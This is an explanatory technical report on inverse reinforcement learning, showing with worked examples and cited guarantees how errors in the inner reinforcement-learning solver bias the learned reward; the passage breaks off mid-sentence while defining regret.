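# Guaranteeing the performance of reinforcement learning inside inverse reinforcement learning

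## What does reinforcement learning do inside inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. The inverse problem arises when people can do a task well but cannot write down what makes one way of doing it better than another. Driving is the standard example. The idea goes back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Economists came to it separately, through the "dynamic discrete choice" models they use to estimate the preferences behind job choices or purchases. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that these are the same probabilistic model as a common form of IRL.

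Most IRL methods use ordinary reinforcement learning as a component. They propose a reward, train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on it, compare that policy with the expert, correct the reward, and repeat. The correction depends on the policy, so a badly trained policy can produce a bad correction, and reinforcement learning seldom comes with a guarantee of how good the trained policy is.

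### Routes, rewards and policies

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They wanted to learn from the routes alone how the drivers traded off time, road type, number of lanes and sharpness of turns.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a problem mathematically. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the taxi problem, each of about 300,000 road segments is a state, and each of about 900,000 possible moves at an intersection is an action. The transitions involve no chance,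 and the destination is a state where the negative rewards stop. To keep the total reward finite, an MDP either ends the episode after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $T$, or uses a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ to shrink the reward of each later step.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected total reward that it collects:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

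Its visitation distribution records how often it visits each state and action. In the discounted case,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers sum to one. Substituting the second formula into the first gives $J(\pi, r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. A policy's return therefore depends on the policy only through where it spends its time, and two policies with the same visitation distribution earn the same return under every reward whatsoever.

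Ziebart and colleagues had too many states, hundreds of thousands, to estimate a separate reward for each, so they described every road segment by 22 features and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_w(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. This leaves only the 22 weights to estimate. If $\mu(\pi)$ denotes the expected (discounted) feature totals that a policy $\pi$ accumulates, then $J(\pi, r_w) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

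### One turn of the loop

The algorithm starts with some weights, for instance that only travel time matters. The inner loop finds a policy that does well under those weights. The algorithm then calculates that policy's feature totals, or estimates them by running the policy, and compares them with the expert's. If the policy makes many more left turns than the taxi drivers do, the drivers probably have a reason to avoid left turns that the weights leave out, so the outer loop increases the penalty for left turns. Changing the reward changes the best policy, so the inner loop has to run again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this alternation as the scheme that most IRL algorithms follow.

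The solver, which carries out the inner loop, can be any algorithm. On a road map, the solver might be a shortest-path search or dynamic programming. For a walking robot, it is usually deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error.

Most later work builds on the version of the loop from the taxi project. Drivers are inconsistent, so only trivial rewards make all of their routes optimal, and many rewards fit the same behaviour (if every reward is zero, every route is optimal). Ziebart and colleagues therefore modelled the expert as choosing routes at random, with a bias towards higher reward. Of the distributions over routes that match the expert's average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a route is proportional to $\exp(w \cdot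 f)$, where $f$ is the route's feature totals. Routes with equal reward are then equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

Chance in the environment complicates this a little. Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain outcomes merely because the outcomes are uncertain, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. The standard formulation therefore counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The model of the expert becomes

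$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_w(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the action choice. The entropy term also makes the optimal policy for each reward unique, so "the optimal policy for the current reward" refers to exactly one thing. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, pose the whole problem as maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which $\pi_w$ gives the expert's actions the highest (discounted) log-probability $L(w)$. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

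$$\nabla L(w) = \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi_w),$$

with $\pi_E$ for the expert. It is the expert's expected features minus those of the optimal policy for the current reward. For a neural-network reward with parameters $\theta$ the formula keeps its shape, and the derivative $\nabla_\theta r$ takes the place of the features.

The first term is a fixed average over recorded data. The second term depends on $\pi_w$, which a solver must first produce. Reinforcement learning supplies this second term inside IRL.

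Suppose a driver has two ways home. The fast route takes 20 minutes and three left turns, and the quiet route takes 30 minutes and no left turns. She takes the quiet route four times in five, so she averages 28 minutes and 0.6 left turns. Suppose also that the proposed reward is minus one for every ten minutes and zero for left turns. The fast route then scores −2 and the quiet one −3, and the maximum-entropy policy takes the fast route 73 percent of the time, averaging 22.7 minutes and 2.19 left turns. The driver's averages minus the policy's are +0.53 for time (in tens of minutes) and −1.59 for left turns. Adding half of each difference to the reward weights reduces the penalty for every ten minutes from 1 to 0.73 and adds a penalty of 0.80 for each left turn. The maximum-entropy policy for the new reward takes the quiet route 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than the driver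 does, so the next update will reduce that share.

Now suppose the solver never finds the fast route and returns a policy that always takes the quiet one. The driver's data and the proposed reward are the same, but the difference is now −0.2 on time and +0.6 on left turns. The update then makes left turns attractive, even though the driver avoids them.

In 2008 the solver was dynamic programming. One backward pass from the destination gives the probability of each action in each state, and one forward pass from the origin gives the visitation frequencies, which determine the second term. On the full Pittsburgh map, however, Ziebart and colleagues used a much faster approximation that compared each observed route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. Gleave and Toyer describe the textbook procedure as repeatedly solving for the policy exactly and then taking a single gradient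 step on the reward. The inner loop dominates the running time because every gradient step requires a full solution. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) still describes the alternation of reward and policy updates as a major bottleneck of the field.

### The same loop as a game

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write the loop as a zero-sum game between a policy player and a reward player:

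$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r).$$

The reward player and the policy player compete over the imitation gap, which is the expert's return minus the learner's under the same reward. The reward player chooses a reward from a fixed class to maximize the gap, and the policy player tries to reduce it. If the reward is linear in features with weights $w$, the gap equals $w \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi))$, where $\mu$ gives a policy's expected features. Its gradient in $w$ is $\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)$, and a reward player that follows this gradient makes the same update as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

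The game provides a guarantee that doesn't require identifying the true reward. Suppose the true reward belongs to the agreed class, and the policy player has a policy whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ under the least favourable reward in that class. Then the policy's gap under the true reward is also at most $\varepsilon$, because the least favourable reward gives the largest gap of any reward in the class.

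The game can be played in two ways, and in each, one player follows a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In what Swamy and colleagues call dual methods, which include maximum-entropy IRL, this is the reward player, and the policy player responds with the best policy for the current reward. In primal methods it is the policy player, which might train on the average of all rewards so far, and the reward player responds with the most damaging reward available. Primal methods that train on an averaged reward demand as much of the solver as dual methods do, since this is also a full reinforcement learning problem.

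### Why not copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to imitate an expert than inverse reinforcement learning. It treats the expert's states and actions as labelled examples and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, so it needs no reinforcement learning solver.

One reason to accept the inner loop is that a learned reward can transfer to situations the expert never encountered. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never reached, whereas a learned preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies anywhere. The taxi study relied on this transfer when it fitted one set of weights to trips with many destinations. On 7,403 held-out trips, the routes predicted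 with those weights matched an average of 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 72.4 percent for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. A learned reward also needs less storage than a policy that works for every destination, which matters more on larger networks. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network of 200 million states. A reward table for such a network needs one entry per state and action, whatever the destination, while a policy table needs that many entries for each destination. With a learned reward, the engineers can score every road segment once, in advance, and then answer each request with a fast graph search.

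The other reason is that an IRL learner practices in the environment during training, so it reaches the states that its own mistakes lead to while it can still correct them. A cloned policy trains only on the expert's states, so a small error can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it makes more errors. Swamy and colleagues credit practice in the environment, along with transfer, for the continued strength of IRL methods on hard imitation problems such as autonomous driving.

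### How good does the policy have to be?

Every formula above assumes that the solver finds an optimal policy. In practice it returns some policy $\hat\pi$, with a solver error of $\max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\hat\pi, r)$ under the proposed reward $r$ (in the maximum-entropy version, both returns include the entropy term). The rest of this report covers how small this error must be for the comparison with the expert to be informative about the reward, and who can guarantee an error that small.

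For a small MDP with known transitions, we can bound the solver error by counting sweeps of dynamic programming. Kang shows that each sweep of the maximum-entropy form multiplies the worst-case error in the estimated action values by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 690 sweeps cut the error a thousandfold. A deep reinforcement learning run on a robot has no such count. It produces a policy and a learning curve, but measuring the solver error would require knowing the best achievable return, which is what the run was trying to find.

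Inverse reinforcement learning might also need only an expert-competitive policy rather than a near-optimal one. A policy is expert-competitive if its return under the proposed reward is at most a small amount below the expert's. This can be easier to achieve when the proposed reward is wrong, because the expert may be far from optimal under it. In the commute example, with a reward for speed alone and no entropy term, the driver averages 28 minutes, which is eight minutes slower than the best possible. A policy that averages 27 minutes is therefore expert-competitive, even though it is seven minutes slower than the optimum.

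Whether that is good enough depends on what the user wants from IRL. Many machine-learning researchers want a policy that performs like the expert. For them the learned reward is only a means to that policy, and it may even be wrong. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the feature totals of learner and expert differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then so do their returns, under every linear reward with weights of length at most one. Economists and cognitive scientists more often want a reward that explains the expert by making the observed behaviour optimal or at least probable. Some users want a reward that they can reuse, so that training on it in a changed environment, or with a different robot body, yields behaviour that the expert would approve of. Zeng and colleagues have this goal in mind when they insist on accurate rewards as well as good policies.

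The signs of a failed solver depend on the goal. For the first goal, the user can run the final policy and compare its feature totals with the expert's, regardless of how the policy was produced. Checking that a reward explains the expert requires knowing what the optimal policy under that reward does, which again requires a good solver. A reusable reward has to be tested in an environment where there may be no expert to compare with.

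## How does a poor policy mislead the reward learner?

The outer loop computes its correction from whatever policy the solver returns. Call that policy $\hat\pi$, and let $\pi_w$ again be the optimal policy for the current weights. The weights should move along $\nabla L(w) = \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi_w)$, but they actually move along $\hat g = \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi)$. The expert's features appear in both expressions and cancel in the difference:

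$$\hat g - \nabla L(w) = \mu(\pi_w) - \mu(\hat\pi).$$

More or better expert data therefore cannot reduce this error. It depends only on how the returned policy's features differ from the optimal policy's.

Feature totals, like returns, are sums over the visitation distribution, and this limits the size of the error:

$$\|\hat g - \nabla L(w)\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \max_{s,a}\|\phi(s,a)\|\; \mathrm{TV}\big(d^{\pi_w}, d^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

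TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of one policy's time that would have to move to match the other policy. Zeng and colleagues derive this bound for general rewards, where the reward gradient $\nabla_\theta r$ replaces $\phi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and features of length at most one, a policy that spends 1 percent of its time in the wrong places can shift the update by up to 2, while the feature totals can reach 100.

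That is a worst case. If a robot takes the wrong corridor and the features don't distinguish the corridors, the update is still correct. Conversely, without an entropy term, a policy can earn the optimal return and still have the wrong features, because two routes may have the same return under the proposed reward but different features. This is one reason the unique optimum of maximum-entropy IRL is useful.

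### Why more samples don't help

An algorithm usually estimates $\mu(\hat\pi)$ by running the policy several times and averaging. The noise in this average has mean zero and shrinks as the number of runs grows. But the update requires $\mu(\pi_w)$, and the difference between $\mu(\hat\pi)$ and $\mu(\pi_w)$ is a bias that more runs do not reduce.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, work out what such a bias does to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of following a noisy gradient in small steps. They allow any bias $b$ with $\|b\|^2 \le m\|\nabla L\|^2 + \zeta^2$ and $m < 1$. The first part may grow with the true gradient, while $\zeta$ covers whatever bias is left when the true gradient is zero. After $K$ sufficiently small steps of size $\eta$,

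$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(w_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta}{K\eta(1-m)} + \frac{\eta\, C\sigma^2}{1-m} + \frac{\zeta^2}{1-m},$$

where $\Delta$ is the initial distance from the best likelihood, $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise and $C$ a bound on how fast the gradient changes. More updates shrink the first term, and smaller steps shrink the second. Neither affects the third, and Ajalloeian and Stich give a case in which the final error is exactly that large. If $\zeta = 0$, however, learning still reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, only more slowly. So a solver may be poor early on, provided that its error shrinks along with the gap between the learner and the expert.

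Changing the optimiser doesn't solve this problem. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) covers a broader family of biased gradients and also finds a constant error term that more iterations don't remove. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) finds a bias term in the convergence rates of Adagrad and RMSProp, two optimisers that adapt their step sizes during training. Proofs about IRL therefore have to limit the solver's error somewhere. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, assumes that the bias of each reward gradient is at most a constant times the error of the critic, the component that estimates the value of actions, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

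### A lock that the solver never opens

Suppose opening a lock takes 20 steps, with two choices at each step. One of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ paths opens it. The expert opens it 90 percent of the time. The reward has a single weight $\theta$, which the agent receives on opening the lock, and there is no discounting.

Under maximum-entropy IRL a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the optimal policy opens the lock with probability

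$$p(\theta) = \frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 1{,}048{,}575}.$$

The correct update is $0.9 - p(\theta)$. It reaches zero when $e^\theta = 9 \times 1{,}048{,}575$, which gives $\theta \approx 16.06$.

If the solver never finds the combination, its policy never opens the lock, and the update is 0.9 whatever the value of $\theta$. The two runs below start at $\theta = 0$ and use a step size of 0.1.

| Updates | θ with an exact solver | θ with a solver that never finds the goal |
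|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 120 | 10.75 | 10.8 |
| 180 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| 500 | 16.0 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 16.06 | 90 |

For about the first 120 updates, the runs are nearly identical, and the failed solver performs close to optimally. At $\theta = 10.8$, even the optimal policy opens the lock less than 5 percent of the time, because a million worthless paths together still outweigh the one good path. A policy that chooses evenly among the worthless paths falls only 0.05 short of the best achievable return of 13.9, entropy included. The solver's failure begins to matter only when the reward is large enough for a competent solver to act on it.

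Raising $\theta$ doesn't help the solver either, because a policy that has never opened the lock has never received the reward. With 100 random attempts per update, the chance of opening the lock even once in the first 180 updates is 1.7 percent. Swamy and colleagues use hard cases of this kind to prove that standard IRL can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon.

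The harm done by a weight of 90 depends on how the reward is used. If someone later trains a capable solver on it, the resulting policy opens the lock practically every time, which is better than the expert does. The weight is useless as an explanation of the expert, because it implies that an attempt fails with probability of about $10^{-33}$, when the expert fails one time in ten. If the reward had a second term, such as a penalty for damaging the lock, a weight of 90 could make that term negligible.

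This can happen even when the solver only partly fails. Suppose it finds the combination but opens the lock with only 95 percent of the correct probability. The update then reaches zero at $\theta \approx 16.75$, and the learned weight is slightly too high. With 85 percent of the correct probability, the policy's success rate can never reach the expert's 90 percent, so every update is at least 0.05 and $\theta$ grows forever. The outcome changes so sharply because the correct update can never be more negative than $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, however large $\theta$ becomes, so it cannot cancel a bias above 0.1. Ajalloeian and Stich construct the same effect with a function whose slope never exceeds 1 and a constant bias of 2, where the iterates diverge to infinity for every step size. On a quadratic function, the slope keeps growing with distance and eventually cancels any fixed bias. *IGT-OMD* (2026)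 computes such a case, in which a constant inner-solver error $\varepsilon$ moves the resting point by a fixed amount and leaves a loss of $\varepsilon^2/2$.

### A local optimum that reverses the update

The failed solver in the lock initially pushes $\theta$ in the right direction. With two features, a bad policy can push it in the opposite direction from the start, as in the commute example, where the solver never found one of the routes. A solver can also get stuck even after finding every option.

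Suppose a rover collects rock samples at one of three sites on a hillside. The currently proposed reward has a weight of 1 on samples and −0.2 on metres climbed.

| Site | Samples | Metres climbed | Proposed reward | Expert's share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 70% |
| Ledge | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Summit | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 25% |

The expert averages 3.0 samples and 1.15 metres of climbing. Weights of 0.62 for samples and −0.88 for climbing reproduce the expert's choices exactly, so the proposed reward overvalues samples and penalises climbing too little. Its maximum-entropy policy goes to the summit on 94 percent of trips and averages 5.76 samples and 3.83 metres. Subtracting these averages from the expert's gives the correct update, −2.76 for samples and −2.68 for climbing, which moves both weights towards their true values.

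Now suppose the solver improves the policy by small changes, as gradient methods do, and starts at the foot. Moving to the ledge lowers the reward by 0.6 and brings no gain, so it stays there. The returned policy collects 2 samples and climbs 0 metres. The update becomes +1.0 for the samples weight and +1.15 for the climbing weight, and both are wrong.

With a step size of 0.1, two of these updates raise the climbing weight to +0.03. The ledge is now slightly better than the foot, so the solver moves up to the summit, and the next update lowers the climbing weight to about −0.26. If the solver starts from the foot in every round, it gets stuck there again. The climbing weight can fall only when it is positive, and by at most 0.285 per update, so it never gets near −0.88.

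Yet the rover's behaviour, averaged over all the rounds, does approach the expert's. With linear rewards and a constant step size $\eta$, adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(\hat\pi_k) - \mu(\pi_E) = \frac{w_0 - w_K}{\eta K},$$

for any solver, however bad. If the weights stay bounded, as they do here, the right-hand side goes to zero. A user who only wants imitation could pick one of the past policies at random for each trip and match the expert's averages, although the reward is wrong in every round. In the lock this doesn't work, because the weight grows as fast as $K$.

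### Where solver error comes from

Few solver errors point in a different direction at each update and average out to zero, which would limit their lasting harm.

Poor exploration causes a one-sided error, even though luck decides which training runs find the goal. Runs that miss the goal visit it too rarely, and no runs offset this by visiting it too often. Averaging over ten random seeds therefore estimates the error more precisely but doesn't remove it. Local optima also depend on where training starts. Restarting from many places makes the error vary more, but the average over those starts is still not the optimal policy. If each round instead continues from the previous round's policy, an unlucky local optimum can last for many updates.

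A limited policy class causes an entirely systematic error. A driving policy whose inputs leave out the traffic lights cannot learn to stop for them, whatever the reward or amount of training. If the expert does stop for them, the model is also misspecified, since no available policy can reproduce the expert's behaviour. The same applies to the lock if the agent's hand slips in 15 percent of attempts and the expert's doesn't.

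Too little training also causes a systematic error in a fairly predictable direction, because the policy stays too close to its starting point, either random behaviour or the solution to an earlier reward. Stale data has a similar effect. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms store and reuse experience from earlier policies. If the outer loop estimates features from that experience, it partly compares the expert with a policy from several rounds ago. Both errors can fade as the reward settles, because the policy can catch up once the reward is barely changing. Zeng and colleagues use this by letting the policy learn on a faster timescale than the reward.

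In Ajalloeian and Stich's bound, the bias from an undertrained or stale policy can shrink with the gradient, in which case the reward learner may still reach the right answer. An unexplored goal or a missing input leaves a bias term $\zeta$ that more training doesn't remove.

### The same problem in structured prediction

Researchers in structured prediction met this problem before IRL researchers. Their models predict outputs with many linked parts, such as a label for every pixel of an image. For an input $x$, the model chooses the output $y$ with the highest score $w \cdot \Phi(x, y)$. Training corrects the weights $w$ by comparing the features of the correct output with those of the highest-scoring one. Finding the highest-scoring output is often intractable, so researchers use an approximate search, which plays the role that reinforcement learning plays in IRL.

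Practitioners often replaced exact inference with a good approximation and hoped that learning would still work. It frequently did, but Kulesza and Pereira (2007) show in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* that it can fail. In their first counterexample, each of three linked nodes takes one of two labels, and a pair of nodes earns its score if their labels agree. Only one pair can agree at a time, so with scores of 4, 3 and 3, the best labelling earns 4. A linear-programming relaxation, which permits fractional labels, can assign half of each label to every node and collect half of every score, for a total of 5. The relaxation has a respectable guarantee, since its value never exceeds one and a half times the true optimum. But on a training set made of the three arrangements of these scores, it returns the uninformative half-and-half answer under any weights that rank the pairs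 correctly, whereas exact search with all weights equal to one gets every example right.

Kulesza and Pereira's second counterexample is closer to the rover. Four nodes should all take the same label, −1 or +1, and the exact answer is the sign of $\alpha + \beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scores that depend on the weights. Loopy belief propagation, an approximate method that passes messages between neighbouring nodes, converges to the sign of $\alpha + 1.089\,\beta$. The two rules disagree only when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nearly cancel, and both training examples are chosen from that region. With weights (1, −1), the approximate method would label both correctly. But the perceptron, a standard learning rule, moves the weights by (−0.05, +0.05) on each pass through the data, directly away from that solution, and never stops. That direction would have been right for an exact solver. Likewise,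 in IRL, the usual update may move away from a reward under which a flawed solver would imitate the expert.

Kulesza and Pereira also prove that the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes with the relaxed solver if some weights separate the correct answers from all the others, including fractional ones, by a margin. The proof tracks the length of the weight vector $w$. An update $g$ changes the squared length by $2\,w \cdot g + \|g\|^2$, and the first term is never positive if the solver's answer scores at least as high as the correct one, even if it isn't the best answer.

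In IRL with a linear reward, $w \cdot \hat g$ is the imitation gap under the proposed reward, so the policy has to do at least as well as the expert under that reward. This is the expert-competitive condition with no slack. The stuck rover violates it because it earns 2 under the proposed reward, while the expert earns 2.77. In the lock, the policy falls short of the expert by $0.9\,\theta$. Whenever the policy falls short, the update makes the weight vector longer and so enlarges a reward that the solver has already failed to optimise. Belief propagation also violates the condition. After one pass from zero, the correct label for the first example has the higher score, but the method returns the other label.

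These counterexamples are tiny and deliberately constructed. Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, tested the problem on four real and two synthetic datasets, where the task was to assign several labels to each item. Their learner repeatedly asks a solver for a wrong labelling that scores too high, corrects the weights, and stops when the solver finds none. A solver that searches only some of the labellings can miss such errors and end training early, whereas a relaxation searches a larger set and misses none. Reinforcement learning resembles the partial search, because it returns a real policy and may overlook better ones. (In the lock, the same kind of oversight keeps the loop running for ever instead of stopping it too soon.)

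In a separate test on random problems, belief propagation found the best labelling more often than greedy search did, but it sometimes returned a terrible one. Models that used belief propagation were much worse than those that used greedy search. On a set of Reuters news articles, the model trained and tested with belief propagation had a loss of 15.80, the same as predicting one fixed set of labels for every article, while the greedy method had a loss of 5.32. Finley and Joachims also built a solver that deliberately returned labellings with about 90 percent of the best possible score. Test loss with this solver barely changed on the four real datasets but nearly doubled on one of the synthetic ones, from 6.86 to 13.19. For a reward learner, this suggests that a solver's worst failures may matter more than its typical quality, although these tasks had at most 14 labels and no sequence of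 actions.

Some approximate solvers are designed to be safe for learning. Vivier-Ardisson, Blondel and Parmentier (2025), in *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers*, note that guarantees in this field still typically assume exact solvers. They change how a local search accepts or rejects each move so that, in the long run, it visits solutions with probability proportional to the exponential of their score, as a maximum-entropy policy does with routes. A short search gives biased estimates, but they prove that learning still converges. Even a single search step gives the gradient of a well-defined loss. *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) describes a similar method in which the number of search steps determines what the learner optimises. One step gives a local form of learning, and more steps bring it closer to learning over all solutions.

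## What can be guaranteed if every policy in the loop is nearly optimal?

The classical guarantees for IRL assume that every policy in the loop is optimal, or nearly optimal, for the proposed reward. The learner then performs about as well as the expert after a limited number of rounds. The proofs also work under the weaker assumption that each policy competes with the expert. However, these guarantees apply to the learner's behaviour and establish very little about the learned reward.

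### The projection algorithm

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. The expert need not be optimal.

Their projection algorithm keeps a mixture of the policies found so far. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so its feature totals are a weighted average of its members' totals. Write $\bar\mu$ for the mixture's totals and $\mu_E$ for the expert's. Each round has four steps:

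1. Propose the reward with weights $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$.
2. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for $w$ and compute its feature totals $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu$, to the point closest to $\mu_E$.

In the rover example, the rover collects samples at the foot, ledge or summit of a hill, and the expert averages 3.0 samples and 1.15 metres of climbing. The initial policy always stays at the foot, with 2 samples and no climbing. The first proposed weights are 1.0 for samples and 1.15 for climbing, which make the summit the best site. The mixture of foot and summit closest to the expert's averages is 73 percent foot and 27 percent summit. It collects slightly too many samples and climbs slightly too little, so the next weights are −0.075 for samples and +0.075 for climbing, which make the ledge the best site.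 Adding the ledge to the mixture gives 69.7 percent foot, 4.6 percent ledge and 25.6 percent summit, compared with the expert's 70, 5 and 25. The distance to the expert's averages falls from 1.52 to 0.11 in the first round and to 0.03 in the second.

Abbeel and Ng prove that, until the distance reaches $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

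The algorithm therefore stops after $O\big(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)$ rounds. At that point the mixture's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under every reward in the class, including the unknown true one.

They assume that the solver returns the optimal policy, to keep the exposition simple. Their experiments met this assumption or came close, because they used exact dynamic programming on a grid of 128 by 128 cells and solved a discretised version of a driving simulator. But the proof uses optimality only to conclude that the new policy scores at least as well as the expert under the proposed weights. In the rover's first round, the expert scores 4.3, the ledge 5.45 and the summit 10.6. A solver that stopped at the ledge would score only about half the optimum, but it would still outscore the expert, so the proof would hold.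 The distance would fall from 1.52 to 1.00, though progress would be slower than with the optimal policy.

### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the same problem as a zero-sum game and track what happens when the solver is imperfect. Their reward weights are non-negative and sum to one. After each round, the reward player multiplies every feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the further the latest policy is ahead of the expert on that feature, and then rescales the weights. This shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags. The solver answers the new weights, and the output is an equal mixture of all the policies. (Swamy and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, list this algorithm among the primal methods. In the original, though, the weights follow the no-regret rule and the policy answers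 them, which makes it a dual method.)

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\bar\pi$ the mixture. With enough demonstrations, and after $N \ge 9\ln k \,/\, \big(2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon'^2\big)$ rounds, Syed and Schapire guarantee with high probability that

$$J(\bar\pi, r^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi_E, r^*) + v^* - \Big(3\varepsilon' + \varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_F + 2\varepsilon_H + \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

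The solver error, $\varepsilon_P$, is added to the bound once, with no multiplier, however many rounds the loop runs. The error in the learner's estimated feature totals, $\varepsilon_F$, is added twice because the algorithm scores each policy with estimated totals, and the proof converts between estimated and true totals under both the proposed reward and the true one. Cutting the demonstrations short adds $\varepsilon_H$. The last term applies when no weighted sum of the features exactly reproduces the true reward. A mismatch of $\varepsilon_R$ in each state can recur at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is multiplied by 200. According to Syed and Schapire, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee degrades similarly, with the solver error added to the bound.

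With multiplicative weights, the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k \ln k$. Suppose the target is a shortfall of 0.1 per step, with no error other than $\varepsilon'$. For 64 features, the constants in the two proofs give about 56,000 rounds for the projection algorithm and 17,000 for multiplicative weights. For 1,000 features, they give 1.15 million and 28,000. These are worst-case bounds, and Abbeel and Ng ran only 30 rounds in their driving experiments.

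The remaining term, $v^*$, is the value of the game and is never negative. It is positive when some policy beats the expert under every allowed reward. This can happen because the reward weights cannot be negative, so the designer fixes in advance whether each feature is good or bad. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire gave the algorithms a demonstration of deliberately bad driving, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both figures. The policy learned by multiplicative weights drove at medium speed, without colliding or leaving the road.

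### Why a perfect solver is not enough

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for the game that doesn't depend on the algorithm used to play it. Suppose the learner has found an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing its own. If the approximation error is $\varepsilon$ per step over a horizon of $T$ steps, the imitation gap is at most $2\varepsilon T$. This bound holds whether the error comes from a restricted policy class, poor optimisation or noisy estimates of the expert's features.

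Their corresponding bound for behavioural cloning is $2\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 100 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the game guarantees a gap of at most 2. The cloning bound is 200, the largest gap possible, so it guarantees nothing. Achieving the game's better bound can require an exponential search for the policy.

Finding an optimal policy for every reward doesn't by itself lead to an equilibrium. In the example of the driver with two ways home, suppose the reward depends only on left turns, with a weight between −1 and 1. The fast route has three left turns, the quiet route has none, and she averages 0.6. If the weight is +1, the optimal policy always takes the fast route. This makes more left turns than she does, so a reward player that responds only to the latest policy switches the weight to −1. The optimal policy then always takes the quiet route, which makes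 too few left turns, and the weight returns to +1. This cycle can repeat forever, in which case the learner averages 1.5 left turns and its gap under the weight −1 stays at 0.9, even though each policy is optimal for its reward.

The fault lies with the reward player, and regret measures it. Let $g_n(r) = J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi_n, r)$ be the gap of the $n$-th policy under reward $r$, and let $r_n$ be the reward proposed in that round. The reward player's average regret over $N$ rounds is

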